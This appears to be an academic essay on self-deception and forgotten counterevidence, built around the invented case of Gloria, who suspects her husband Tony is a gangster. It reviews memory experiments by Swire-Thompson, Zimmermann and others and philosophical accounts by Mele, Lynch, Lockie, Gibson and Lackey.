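Studies of amnesia separate an attitude more clearly from the memory of its cause. In 1985 Marcia Johnson, Jung Kim and Gail Risse reported an experiment with patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men and heard a flattering description of one and a damning one of the other. About three weeks later, most preferred the man who had been described flatteringly, although they could recall almost nothing of what they had heard. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues had amnesic patients choose between art prints. Afterward the patients liked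 the chosen prints more than before and the rejected ones less, as healthy people tend to, although they did not remember which they had chosen.

A patient can prefer one man's face to another's, though, without believing that the other man steals, for example. If Gloria were like these patients, she might feel uneasy when Tony came home and not know why. By Lynch's test, she would not then believe that he was a gangster, because she wouldn't think so when she considered the question. But the unease might well make her slower to conclude that he was decent.

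### When a corrected belief comes back

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from studies in which people change their minds and then, weeks later, have changed them back. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues followed 612 American adults for a month in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. Participants rated 16 common myths and 16 facts from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Two thirds of them then read a short correction of each myth and a confirmation of each fact. To correct the myth that the mercury in vaccines can cause harm, the researchers explained that vaccines contain a form of mercury that the body quickly gets rid of, and cited a World Health Organization panel.

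These participants rated every claim again straight away and once more after a month. Both times, they also said whether the experimenters had told them that the claim was true or false. They believed a myth 11.7 per cent of the time immediately after the corrections and 27.4 per cent of the time a month later.

Belief in a corrected claim could return because people forget the correction, or because they remember it but no longer find it convincing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues sorted the answers by what people remembered, and nearly all the returning belief came with a failure of memory. Cases in which someone believed the claim and thought the experimenters had called it true rose from 4.1 to 15.6 per cent. Cases in which someone believed the claim but wasn't sure what they had been told rose from about 0.6 to 5.6 per cent. Cases in which someone remembered that the claim had been called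 false and believed it anyway barely changed, going from 7.0 to 6.2 per cent.

They also gave each person a score for how far belief had returned:

(rating after a month − rating just after the correction) / (rating before the correction − rating just after it)

The score is the share of the drop in belief that was later reversed, so a rating that fell from 7 to 2 and climbed back to 4 scores 2/5, or 0.4. This score correlated at 0.58 with poor memory of the corrections. Because neither measure is perfectly reliable, Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimated that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only 0.72. Dividing 0.58 by 0.72 gives 0.81, and squaring that gives the study's headline figure, that memory explained 66 per cent of the variance in the return of belief. Without the adjustment for reliability, the figure would be 34 per cent.

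This strong association is what we would expect if people worked out their opinions afresh from what they could remember. But "explained" is a statistical term here. The study did not make some participants forget and others remember, so the forgetting may not have caused the belief to return.

A participant's belief could also shape what she remembers being told. If she has drifted back to thinking that mercury in vaccines is harmful and has no clear memory of the correction, she may reason that the claim is true, so the experimenters probably said it was true. The most common error fits this explanation rather well. Most of those who believed a myth after a month remembered being told it was true, whereas someone who had merely forgotten the correction should answer that she isn't sure. (They had also seen 16 confirmed facts, so some of them may just have mixed up the items.) Participants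 also gave both answers on the same scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which makes it easy for one answer to influence the other. Half answered the memory questions first and half answered the belief questions first, and the order made no difference. This is some evidence that giving one answer didn't affect the other, but a person can infer what she was told from what she believes without reporting her belief first.

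The forgetting and the change in belief might instead have a common cause. A participant who skimmed the correction would probably have forgotten it, and would probably have formed only a weak new opinion, which then faded on its own.

The result is also hard to apply to Gloria because the memory test asked only whether the experimenters had called the claim true or false, which is closer to a conclusion than to the evidence for it. Someone could fail this test and still remember that vaccines contain the harmless sort of mercury, or pass it after forgetting every reason. So the study doesn't show what happens when someone remembers a verdict but forgets the reasons for it. It does show that people can forget a verdict within a month, even after writing it down, which counts against the view that stored conclusions are safe.

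People also did not need a motive to forget in this way. The myths were mostly unemotional, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues see little evidence in this line of research that belief returns faster when a correction goes against someone's worldview.

### Bad news about one's intelligence

Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020) uses experiments to study how motives affect people's beliefs after unwelcome test results. Zimmermann gave students in Bonn ten puzzles of a kind often used to measure intelligence, and told them so. He placed each student in a group of ten and asked how likely she thought it was that she ranked in the top half. Then he picked three of the other nine at random and told her whether she had scored above or below each of them. The feedback counted as positive if she had beaten at least two of the three, and negative otherwise.

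Because of the random selection, two students with the same rank could get different feedback, so any later difference between them is due to the feedback, not their ability. Each student had to repeat the feedback on the next screen, so inattention can't explain much of the difference either.

Different groups then took different tests. The belief figures below are the average change in students' estimates from before the feedback, in percentage points. The recall figures are the share of students who correctly remembered how many of the three they had beaten.

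| Test | Students | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, on the same day | 178 | down 14.2 | up 10.8 |
| Belief, after a month, as a surprise | 109 | down 3.8 | up 11.1 |
| Belief, after a month, announced in advance | 115 | down 15.8 | up 12.8 |
| Recall, after a month, for €2 | 119 | 50% correct | 91% correct |
| Recall, after a month, for €50 | 115 | 77% correct | 85% correct |

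Positive feedback had a lasting effect on students' estimates of their own intelligence, but the effect of negative feedback had mostly faded a month later. Zimmermann reports that students tested immediately after negative feedback put their chance of being in the top half at 46 per cent on average, while those tested a month later put it at 54. Another 52 students received no feedback, and their estimates moved by only 0.2 points on average over the month, so students don't simply become more confident in their intelligence as time passes.

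The recall groups suggest why. All but one of the students in the €2 group still knew their feedback about twenty minutes after receiving it, but a month later half of those with bad news got it wrong or said they didn't recall it. Those who got it wrong tended to remember it as better than it was.

Students who had received bad news had also forgotten more of what surrounded the feedback. Before mentioning the feedback, Zimmermann asked students to describe the parts of the earlier session. Two of the six parts concerned the intelligence test, and students with good news described 1.3 of them on average, against 0.8 for students with bad news. For the four unrelated parts, the averages were 1.6 and 1.5. Zimmermann infers that to keep the feedback out of mind, people also have to avoid whatever would remind them of it. In Gloria's case, that would mean forgetting the whole evening on which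 she read the headline, as well as the headline itself.

So far this looks like the case that Lynch conceded. People lost unwelcome evidence and, with it, the belief that rested on it. But the experiment has an important gap because no student took both tests. Beliefs recovered in one group and memories failed in another, so we have to infer that the students who forgot were the ones whose confidence came back.

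A rough calculation suggests that forgetting might not be the whole explanation. If the half who remembered their bad news had kept the full drop of 14.2 points, and the other half had returned to their old estimate, the average drop after a month would have been 7.1 points. The actual drop was 3.8. I wouldn't rely much on the difference, because students who misremembered their bad news as good would make the average drop smaller, and the margin of error around 3.8 just about reaches 7.1. But some students may have remembered the bad news correctly and decided that they had been unlucky in the three people drawn.

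Zimmermann considers whether belief came first here too, with students drifting back to an optimistic view of themselves, which then made good news easier to recall. He replies that this wouldn't explain why they forgot the test itself. He also finds that students who were pessimistic from the start still recalled good news better. Both replies have some force, but the second is based on only the 38 students who had put their chances below even, and the difference among them is not statistically significant without an adjustment for their rank.

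Another reading is that the students tested after a month may have retrieved the last estimate they had given. The design makes this hard to dismiss, because they had stated an opinion only once before, prior to receiving the feedback, and nobody had asked them to draw a conclusion from the feedback. If so, a stored conclusion persisted, as Harman would expect, but it was the one they had formed before the feedback.

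### What fifty euros brought back

Paying students €50 instead of €2 raised correct recall of negative feedback from 50 to 77 per cent. It made no significant difference to recall of positive feedback, but that was already so good that there was little room for improvement. Zimmermann concludes that students had suppressed their memories of negative feedback without destroying them.

The students who stood to win €50 surely tried harder to remember. But trying harder works only if the memory still exists, so their success is evidence that the forgetting was a failure of retrieval rather than erasure.

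A better objection is that the larger reward could also have produced more correct guesses. At €2, about a quarter of the students with bad news chose "I don't recall", which earned nothing, instead of guessing. (In a separate memory task that was hard but involved no bad news, picking out three-digit numbers, only 1 person in 45 chose that option. This suggests that the students with bad news were not just admitting that they couldn't remember.) With €50 on offer, hardly anyone would pass up a guess. But if all of that quarter had picked one of the four possible answers at random, correct recall would have risen only from 50 to about 56 per cent, far short of the 77 per cent seen at €50.

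But the students may have done a little better than guess at random. Suppose everyone who answered wrongly or not at all at €2 had thought hard, worked out that the news must have been bad, and then guessed between beating nobody and beating one person. Half of them would have been right, bringing the total to 75 per cent. The actual result is so close to this that we can't conclude that the students recovered the exact feedback.

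The students might have inferred that the news was bad from how hard they found the puzzles, but that seems unlikely to have been enough, since most of them had rated their chances as better than even after doing the same puzzles. More probably they remembered being disappointed, in which case they had kept some of the bad news even if they had forgotten the number. A dim memory like that would be as bad for Gloria as almost remembering the Mob.

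The comparison is also weaker because Zimmermann did not assign students to the €2 and €50 groups at random. He tested the €2 group early in 2016 and the €50 group in October 2017, and the two intakes might have differed. He also asked the €50 group only what they remembered. Those who recovered the bad news would probably also have lowered their opinion of themselves, but nobody checked whether they did.

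I don't think this conflicts with Anderson and Green's finding that forgetting persisted when people were offered rewards. Their participants were already trying to recall each word, so a reward gave them little extra reason to try. But a student offered €2 to recall that she had done badly on an intelligence test may prefer not to try, and the €50 reward may have worked mostly by overcoming that reluctance.

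"Suppression" may not be the right word for what the students did during the month. The gap between good and bad news in the €2 group was 41 percentage points, whereas blocking a memory in the Think/No-Think task lowers recall by about 6. Perhaps a month of earnest avoidance has a larger effect than a dozen attempts on a screen. But students with good news may also have told their friends about it and thought back on it with pleasure, while the others did not. Rehearsal would then preserve the good news, and the bad news would fade through ordinary forgetting without anyone suppressing it.

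The group with advance warning fits this explanation quite well. After these students got their feedback, Zimmermann told them that in a month they would have to judge their rank and that accuracy would be important. A month later, bad news affected their beliefs as much as it had affected other students' beliefs on the day of the feedback. They may have given up suppressing it or made a point of remembering it, but we can't tell which from the experiment. Warning students that they would have to decide whether to enter a competition had a similar effect.

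### Replications and later studies

Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the €2 recall test in Lyon and again with a representative sample of Americans. They wanted to rule out mood as the explanation for Zimmermann's result. People recall things that match their mood more easily, and most people, students especially, are in a fairly good mood most of the time. Zimmermann's students might therefore have remembered good news because they were happy rather than because they wanted to think well of themselves.

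In Lyon, 294 students came back after a month and watched film clips chosen to make them happy, sad or neither before trying to recall their feedback. The sad students recalled good news correctly 88 per cent of the time and bad news 77 per cent, although they should have remembered bad news better if mood were responsible. In the neutral group, the figures were 89 and 75 per cent. Among the 753 Americans, who were tested after only ten days, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, and the gap was no smaller among those whose usual mood was low.

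So bad news seems harder to recall, and mood doesn't account for it. But the 14-point gap in the neutral group is about a third of Zimmermann's 41. The Lyon students remembered their bad news about as well when offered €2 as the Bonn students did when offered €50. I think the smaller gap is the better guide, partly because striking first results tend to shrink in later studies and partly because the American survey, the largest of these samples, found a gap of only 9 points. On these numbers, most people who receive unwelcome news about their intelligence can still report it weeks later.

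Neither of the new studies asked people what they believed at the end, so they can't show whether forgetting evidence changed those beliefs. *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections* (Maier and Quint, 2025) comes closer. Its participants watched the price of a stock go up and down in each of ten markets. Some stood to gain if prices rose and others if they fell, so the same price movement was good news for some and bad news for others. Three days later, participants saw one more movement in each market, tried to recall the earlier ones, and invested again.

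People remembered the past in their own favour, and this bias affected what they believed about the stocks and what they did with their money. Maier and Quint compared each person's stated belief with the belief that person would have reached by reasoning correctly from the full record. Faulty memory and faulty reasoning each accounted for about half of the error.

This experiment is the best evidence here that losing evidence changes beliefs, because the same people supplied both the memories and the beliefs. But the setting almost forced them to work out their opinions afresh. Few people would have a settled view of a made-up company three days later, and they had just been asked to reconstruct its history. The experiment shows what happens to people like the first Gloria, who consults her evidence, but not how common they are.

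Outside intelligence tests and stocks, the pattern is less regular. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reviews experiments in which people divide money between themselves and a stranger and later try to recall how much they gave. In experiments by Carlson and colleagues, people who had given less than they considered fair remembered giving more than they had. People who had met their own standard didn't make this error on average, and the error was smaller when a computer had made the choice.

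A study by Saucet and Villeval is harder to reconcile with the result for €50. Paying people for accurate recall improved memory of the amounts among those who had chosen the fairer option, but not among those who had reason to be ashamed of their choice. The delay was only eight minutes and the stakes were different, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does mean we can't count on payment to bring back an unwelcome memory.

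Memory can also add to the welcome evidence. Prati and Saucet describe an experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao in which people looked at puzzles and said whether they had solved them in an intelligence test months earlier. People forgot the puzzles they had failed more than the ones they had solved, and they tended to remember solving puzzles they had failed or never seen. If Gloria's memory worked like this, she wouldn't need to lose all of C−, because C+ would be growing.

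### Which conclusion comes back

Whether people consult their evidence or their earlier verdict seems to depend on whether they formed a judgement when the evidence arrived. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park made this point in 1986, when they distinguished judgements that people form as information comes in from those they have to form later, from memory. They expected what people remember to predict what they think only for the second kind. A juror who makes up her mind during the trial may remember mostly the evidence for the side she voted against.

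An estimate of one's chance of being in the top half of ten strangers is a good example of the second kind. Hardly anyone has such a number in memory, so when an experimenter asks for it, people have to make it up from whatever occurs to them. By contrast, if Gloria concluded "My husband is a gangster", she thought it explicitly, and it was probably her most important thought all year. She would have had every opportunity to store it. Lynch therefore conceded too much about the stronger version of her story, because Gloria could forget the headline, the odd hours and every puzzling incident and still know what she had concluded about Tony.

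In the weaker version, she only asks herself whether Tony is in the Mob and then shuts the paper, so she has no new verdict to store. She has only her old verdict, held for months, that he is a good man, and if she forgets C−, nothing will stop it from coming back. Roughly the same thing happened to the students in Bonn, who had stated an opinion before the bad news and never stated another. Since she never stopped believing p, forgetting would only protect a belief she already had.

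Some people will fall between the two. Gloria might believe for a week that Tony is a gangster, then gradually return to her older and much better rehearsed opinion, as people did with the myths they had rated false a month earlier. These experiments don't rule that out. But the participants were mostly reading about topics like vaccines, and little depended on whether they remembered. Gloria's safety may depend on whether she is right about Tony, and she may have to decide whether to have children with him or sign the papers for his uncle's new warehouse. In that respect she is more like the students Zimmermann warned than the ones he surprised, and the warned students' bad news was still affecting their beliefs a month later.

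## Keeping evidence out of play without forgetting it

If looking away rarely makes people forget, most people who deceive themselves must do it another way. They might never come across C−, remember it without using it, take it as evidence of something else, or forget it as time passes. Of the ways philosophers have described, only forgetting over time requires a person to intend the false belief, and only when she relies on the passage of time to make her forget.

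### Waiting to forget

The official who shreds the records of her crime and forges a diary is counting on forgetting that she did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this kind of solution, in which the deception is spread over time, to Sorensen (1985), in *Self-deception and scattered events*, and to José Bermúdez. Mele (2000), in *Self-Deception Unmasked*, gives a related example in which the deceiver and the deceived are two people, not one person at different times like the official. Someone posts a letter containing a lie and has come to believe the lie by the time the letter arrives. The writer still deceives the reader, though by then both believe the lie.

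She relies on the normal fading of memory, which the philosopher Mark Johnston calls an "autonomous means" because it works whether or not she keeps her plan in mind. Shredding the records also removes many cues that could bring the memory back, whereas Gloria's cue is her spouse.

Some people who use this method can remember their plan afterwards. An unbeliever who has read Pascal might set out to acquire faith because it seems prudent, succeed, and later decide that God led her to the truth in an odd way. The official's plan works only if she forgets it, because a diary she remembered forging would prove nothing to her.

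Her weak point is assuming that a year is long enough. Mele's case of Ike is more believable. Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Hardly anyone remembers how well they spoke in class on an ordinary day. But an official who has broken the law has probably told herself so explicitly, and people often remember a conclusion like that after forgetting the details.

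Robert Audi, replying to Mele, says Ike's case is only "self-caused deception". Once the trick has worked, Ike is in the same position as anyone who trusts a good forgery, with none of the inner tension that Audi thinks self-deception involves. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself on purpose but thinks the case is remote from ordinary self-deception. So intentionalists have a coherent example, but it doesn't support attentionalism, because Ike's attention has nothing to do with his success.

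### Bias without a plan

On Mele's account of the ordinary cases, a desire that p can affect which evidence a person gathers or how she treats it once she has it. Suppose a historian of philosophy hopes that Plato shared her view. She searches the texts for passages that suggest he did, and consults the commentaries she expects to agree with her. She finds some obscure support but misses fairly obvious contrary evidence. She has nothing to forget, because she never gathered C−.

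Sid and Don, by contrast, have the evidence and misread it. Sid could list every occasion on which Roz turned him down. Mele's version of Sam, whose wife Sally is having an affair, also remembers all his evidence but misreads it. People have seen Sally in public with a Mr Jones, and Sam takes this as a sign of her innocence because he thinks she would hide an affair. He may also ask Sally to explain herself, though she is not a neutral source.

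Attention matters most in the case of Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father recently died. She lingers over photographs and memories of playing with him, and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does this on purpose because it comforts her. As a result, she comes to believe, falsely, that he cared more for her than for anyone else.

Beth still has the unhappy memories, but she seldom uses them. If they don't occur to her when she asks herself whom her father loved best, Lynch's criterion implies that she has forgotten them, at least for the moment. But she needs to forget much less than Gloria does. She never concluded that her father preferred her brothers, so she has no such conclusion to lose, and the evidence about a parent's affections is usually mixed. A change in recall too small to rescue Gloria's opinion of Tony might be enough to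 settle Beth's question.

Bermúdez asks why desires bias belief on some occasions and not on others. William Talbott answers that the person has a hidden intention to deceive himself only on the occasions when the bias occurs. Mele replies that something must have caused him to form the intention on those occasions, and this other cause could have biased him directly.

People can do this without noticing. The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith, also replying to Mele, point out that each step can look reasonable by itself, and the bias shows only when someone compares many judgements. In a survey that Mele cites, a quarter of a million high-school seniors (25 per cent of those asked) put themselves in the top 1 per cent for getting along with others. At least 24 in every 25 of them were wrong, but nobody could tell from a single answer whether that student was wrong.

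### Who is doing the steering?

Lockie doubts that accounts like this can do without an unconscious agent. His objection to Joe's wandering attention is one case of a general dilemma. To learn an unwelcome truth, a person has to take certain steps, such as attending to the evidence and working out what it means. If she misses a step because it just failed to happen, as it might after a stroke, she is mistaken but hasn't deceived herself. If something prevented the step *because* of where it would lead, then some part of her must already have taken it, or that part could not have known where it would lead. That part knows the truth and is hiding it from the rest of her.

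Lockie concedes that Beth escapes the dilemma. Remembering her father going off without her hurts, whatever that shows about his affections, so she can avoid the memory without interpreting it. But a wife working late, or going to the theatre with a man who might be her brother, is not painful in itself. These facts trouble Sam only as evidence of an affair, so Lockie concludes that Sam first drew the inference and then avoided it.

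He makes the same distinction with Michael, who as a child watched his mother die of bowel cancer and has avoided everything medical since. If Michael ignores a changing mole, he may just not know what such moles can mean, but if he ignores the symptoms of bowel cancer, he has probably recognised them.

But people can abandon a line of thought because of where it seems to be heading. Someone adding up a pile of bills may stop when the running total becomes alarming, without knowing the final sum even unconsciously. Sam likewise needs only a suspicion of where his thinking would lead, and he can be fully aware of that suspicion, since a friend has told him about Mr Jones.

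Lockie anticipates this kind of reply and says that stopping just short of the forbidden conclusion still leaves a powerful conflict in the mind, which something has to manage. That is fair, but Sam's conflict is between a hope and a suspicion, and people manage such conflicts quite openly.

Joe is harder to explain because his attention moves away without his noticing that there is anything to avoid. Perhaps he recoiled consciously at first and the recoil became a habit, as braking does for an experienced driver. Such a habit should respond to familiar reminders but miss new ones. If Joe also avoided subtle new evidence that took some working out, Lockie's explanation would look much more plausible.

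### Looking for flaws

Lynch argued in 2014 that turning away from unwelcome evidence (C−) doesn't work. In his later theory, self-deceivers mostly contest it. He opens with the example of PJ Howard, whose partner was convicted in a 2008 murder-conspiracy trial in Ireland of hiring a hitman to kill Howard and his two sons. Howard refused to believe she was guilty. He defended her in court, visited her in prison and paid private investigators to verify her story that it was all a shakedown.

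Fighting seemed to face a dilemma of its own, because a bad reason for doubting the evidence is either an honest mistake or a trick that the person can see through. Lynch now accepts something close to the first option. The self-deceiver wants p to be true and finds it under threat, so she intentionally searches for flaws in C−. The search is not improper. Her bias comes from failing to examine the welcome evidence as energetically, including any flaws she thinks she has found in C−. This failure is unintentional, so she can know exactly what she is doing without knowing that she is being unfair.

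On this view, she is trying to establish that p and has no plan to make herself believe it. Howard's behaviour fits this rather well, since a man who only wanted to feel better would have had little reason to hire investigators.

Lynch's main evidence is a 1992 experiment in which Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken repeated Kunda's study of caffeine and breast disease. They compared women who drank no coffee with women who drank two to seven cups a day. The women read an article describing four studies, three supporting a link between caffeine and the disease and one opposing it. The researchers had put weaknesses into all four. The coffee drinkers were less convinced of the link than the other women. A memory test gave no sign that they had skipped the unwelcome studies, but they listed more weaknesses in those studies than the other women did, and fewer in the reassuring one.

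This counts against the idea that people protect their beliefs mainly by looking away, at least in the few minutes it takes to read an article. It is weaker evidence for the intention that Lynch describes. The questionnaire asked all the women to list strengths and weaknesses, so they were all searching at the experimenters' request, and the coffee drinkers may have just been quicker to accept a criticism they liked. In a 1981 study by Dieter Frey, people who believed they had done badly on an intelligence test preferred to read articles critical of such tests. This supports Lynch more directly, because people choose what to read on purpose.

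Lynch doesn't discuss Lockie, but his theory suggests another answer to him. The self-deceiver herself knows that C− is a threat, so no hidden part of her has to detect it. She then notices what she is looking for and little else. This answer works for Sam and Howard, but not for Joe, who isn't looking for anything.

### Leaving well alone

In *Self-deception as omission*, Gibson (2020) thinks that Lockie's objection succeeds against Mele, and avoids it by separating how a belief forms from how a person keeps it. Beliefs often form automatically. For example, many people who are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, immediately think the ball costs ten cents, though it costs five. This answer comes to them without any choice, but they can still choose whether to check it.

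On Gibson's account, self-deception can begin with a belief acquired in this way or through wishful reasoning. The person deceives herself if, because she wants the belief to be true, she then intentionally omits to "seek, recognize, or appreciate" available evidence against it, and so keeps believing it. Suppose a medical test often misses a disease the first time but is reliable when repeated. A woman who has the disease tests negative and believes she is well. At this point she is only misinformed, but if she declines to find out how reliable the test is because she likes the result, she is deceiving herself.

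She never intends to acquire a false belief, and she doesn't need to recognise any particular evidence as threatening, because her present belief is comfortable enough that she keeps it. This answers Lockie when she has not yet gathered the evidence, but it works less well for the rest of Gibson's definition. Someone could clearly intentionally not *seek* a second test. But to intentionally not *appreciate* a result she has already read, she would seem to need some idea of what it means, and Lockie could then ask his question again.

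Gloria's case falls on both sides of this line. In the weaker version of her story, where she only wonders whether Tony is in the Mob, omission describes her better than attentionalism does. She already believes in him, shuts the paper, and never asks what the uncle distributes, all of which she can do with the headline still in her memory. But she has also just noticed that months of odd incidents fit together, and she can't undo that by not asking questions.

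### Forgetting that nobody wanted

All these people have a desire that p, but *Norm-induced forgetting* (Caravà 2024) describes someone who loses information without such a desire. Simon, John and Mary have the same job at a technology company. Simon hears Mary's project proposal at a meeting and again over coffee, writes a report of the meeting and discusses the proposals by email. Four weeks later he can recall John's proposal and his own but not Mary's, even when John and Mary tell him about it at length. He is healthy and well rested, and he wants to remember.

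Caravà suggests that Simon has absorbed social norms about how much attention and respect women's ideas deserve at work. She defines social norms as informal rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Simon may follow these norms without knowing it, and might reject them if anyone spelled them out. They weaken his motivation to keep searching his memory. They also make Mary's idea clash with his picture of a technology professional as male, and this clash interferes with retrieval.

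If Simon thinks that Mary contributes little, he has now lost some evidence against that belief. But he didn't intend to lose it, and he need not want the belief to be true, so he wouldn't count as a self-deceiver on either Mele's account or Lynch's.

Caravà calls the explanation hypothetical, and Simon is an invented character, so his case can't show that norms ever work like this. She also assumes that the proposal is still in his memory, since he wrote about it and expected to need it again, but that shows only that he once stored it. If he still remembers nothing after two colleagues have described it to him, erasure explains this at least as well as a blocked memory does. Her figures on the neglect of women's work are suggestive but indirect, because people can fail to cite work they remember well. Women hold about 25 per cent of tenured posts in American philosophy and make up about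 10 per cent of the contemporary authors whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites most.

### Available for one purpose and not another

Most English speakers can spell "dreamt", but far fewer can name a word that ends in "mt" when asked. The information is in their memory in both cases, and whether they can use it depends on the task.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo build a general theory on this kind of observation in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021). They argue that we can't predict what people will do from a single list of the information they have. We need a table that gives, for each task or prompt, the information available for it. For Gloria, part of the table might look like this:

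| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Telling a detective what was in the paper | The headline about the uncle |
| Deciding whether to answer the phone at two in the morning | The headline and the odd hours |
| Judging what sort of man Tony is | His generosity, his friends, how he treats her |

In another reply to Mele, Kent Bach describes a husband who shows a similar pattern. The husband regularly asks his wife where she has been, as though he believed she was unfaithful, but he doesn't think she is. His suspicion is available to him when he chooses what to ask her, but not when he forms an opinion of her.

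The table also shows that Lynch's criterion of forgetting is ambiguous. C− is relevant to all three of Gloria's tasks but comes to mind for only two of them. She has forgotten it for the purpose of judging Tony, but not for talking to detectives.

Such a table may let us describe literally what Davidson could describe only with a metaphor. John Barnden, who finds Mele's account appealing, points out that Davidson's partitions depend on picturing the mind as a physical space with boundaries that nothing can cross. With a table, we can define a boundary without that picture, by saying that two pieces of information are on opposite sides if no task makes both of them available. A person can also believe p in one row and not-p in another without any row containing a contradiction, which makes the static puzzle much less mysterious. Psychologists could test for a boundary by setting people different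 tasks.

But this captures only part of what Davidson meant. He thought that a desire *causes* the division. A table of who can recall what for which purpose would look much the same if an awkward spelling caused it instead. Elga and Rayo's proposal describes the pattern, but we would still need Mele, Lynch or Lockie to explain how it came about.

Another problem is that what Carlos walls off is ordinarily the rule that he should take all his evidence into account. The table shows if his two failed driving tests don't occur to him when he predicts how the next one will go. But if they do occur to him and he gives them no weight, the information is available for the task, so the table shows nothing wrong. Davidson's account allows for this second case, which is the more irrational of the two.

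The table also doesn't show how long the rows will stay separate. Real questions often combine tasks that the table separates. If a lawyer asks Gloria whether she still trusted her husband after reading about his uncle, she has to recall the headline and judge Tony at the same time.

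## What it is reasonable to believe after losing counterevidence

Suppose Gloria has managed to lose C− after all. She believes that Tony is a decent man, and when she searches her memory, she finds his generosity and his many friends but nothing that counts against him. Her opinion fits all the evidence she can find, but only because she spent months refusing to think about the rest.

Epistemologists call this the problem of forgotten defeat. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The problem arises when someone acquires a defeater, keeps the belief anyway and then forgets the defeater. The weaker version of Gloria's story fits this pattern because she kept believing p after the headline gave her good reason to doubt it. In the stronger version, she gave up p and returned to it after losing C−, which raises much the same question about her new belief.

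According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, many philosophers deny that forgetting a defeater can leave a belief better justified than it was before. Jackson's slogan for this view is "garbage in, garbage out". Others, including Richard Feldman and Matthew McGrath, reply that someone who has lost her reasons to doubt has only reasons to believe, or at least no reason to stop believing.

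### Sally and the broccoli

Alvin Goldman published the best-known pair of cases in 1999, and Sakuragi (2024) discusses them at length in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*. In the first case, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified and, if true, counts as knowledge. In the second case, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and has also forgotten the source. Goldman thinks this belief is unjustified, although Sally may now have exactly the same thoughts about broccoli in both cases.

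The two Sallys are a problem for present-state theories (usually called "time-slice" theories), on which a person's justification depends only on her current state. If a present-state theorist says that the first Sally is justified because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, then the second Sally is justified too, because she also seems to remember it. If he cites something that only the first Sally has, it must be something common. People have forgotten where they learned most of what they know, and he presumably doesn't want to conclude that they no longer know it.

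Earl Conee and Richard Feldman cite the feeling of remembering, and add that Sally has probably picked up fresh evidence, since the benefits of broccoli are common knowledge. Sakuragi replies that this second point doesn't cover less familiar facts, and argues instead that the two Sallys probably differ even now. Keeping a belief for a year takes a set of connected dispositions, and a person who lost everything that supported the belief would usually lose the belief too. So a belief that began with good evidence tends to come with surviving dispositions that give the believer grounds for it. This may well be true of most people, but it doesn't help with two Sallys who have the same dispositions. A present-state theorist has to say that both of them are justified or that neither is.

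Gloria is better placed than the second Sally, who never had a good reason for her belief. Gloria still has C+, which is real evidence for p, so forgetting only has to remove the evidence against p, not supply a justification for it.

### Whether the past counts

Another wife, whose husband's uncle has never been in the newspapers, might now have exactly the same beliefs, memories and feelings as Gloria. It is hard to see why trusting her husband tonight would be reasonable for her but not for Gloria. Present-state theories explain this easily, because they hold that what it is reasonable to believe depends only on a person's present state of mind, which is the same for both women.

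On historical theories, a person's past can directly affect whether their belief is justified, even if it has left no trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this by Kelly. Two people finish a long piece of reasoning in the same state of mind, but one of them made a serious mistake along the way. Only the other seems justified in believing the conclusion. If a mistake that left no trace can count against a belief, then forgotten counterevidence, such as a headline, might too.

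Yet not all historical theories count Gloria's belief as unjustified. The most influential is process reliabilism, on which a belief's justification depends roughly on the reliability of the process that forms or keeps it. Memory can preserve justification only if the belief already had some. Gloria's belief lost its justification when she read the headline, so on this theory it presumably has none now. Epistemic conservatism, also a historical theory, holds that having believed something gives a person some reason to go on believing it, and McGrath concludes that beliefs in memory are "innocent until proven guilty". If Gloria gave up her belief after forgetting the evidence against p, she would be changing her mind for no reason.

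The reliabilist needs a different argument in the stronger version, where Gloria's belief in p is new. She infers it from true, well-supported beliefs about Tony's kindness. The reliabilist could object that judging people after removing unfavorable information about them from one's memory is unreliable. That seems fair, but the same inference can also be described as judging a man by how he treats his wife, which sounds much more reliable.

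The two kinds of theory also differ over whether it matters if Gloria's memory of the headline was erased or she can't recall it. For most historical theorists it hardly matters, because the headline made her belief less reasonable on the evening she read it. Present-state theorists hold that an erased headline no longer counts, but they still have to decide, as with the man who trusts the newscaster, whether a memory that a person can't recall does. It seems most sensible to say that a memory counts less the harder it is to recall.

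Under these theories, it doesn't matter in itself that Gloria caused the loss. A wife who forgot the same headline after a blow to the head would be exactly as reasonable as Gloria. If Gloria seems less reasonable, we need some other explanation.

### Nora forgets her prejudice

In *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, Lackey (2005) argues that memory can turn an unjustified belief into a justified one. Most of the discussion has focused on two of her cases, which Senor (2007) restates before replying in *Preserving Preservationism*.

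In one example, Nora's college friends have convinced her that atheists are unreliable sources. Her friend Calvin, an atheist who is extremely reliable, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Caught off guard, she believes him without thinking about his atheism. Several years later she has lost her prejudice simply by forgetting it, but she still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey says that Nora didn't know at first that Hitler was raised a Christian, because her view of atheists was a defeater, but that she knows it now.

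In the other case, Arthur's aunt tells him, correctly, that the mayor takes bribes. The newspapers all deny it as part of a cover-up. Arthur never reads newspapers, but he should, and if he did he would have reason to doubt his aunt. Later the cover-up becomes public knowledge, and Arthur misses that too. Lackey thinks Arthur then comes to know that the mayor takes bribes. Nobody forgets anything in Arthur's case, so it is less relevant to Gloria than Nora's is.

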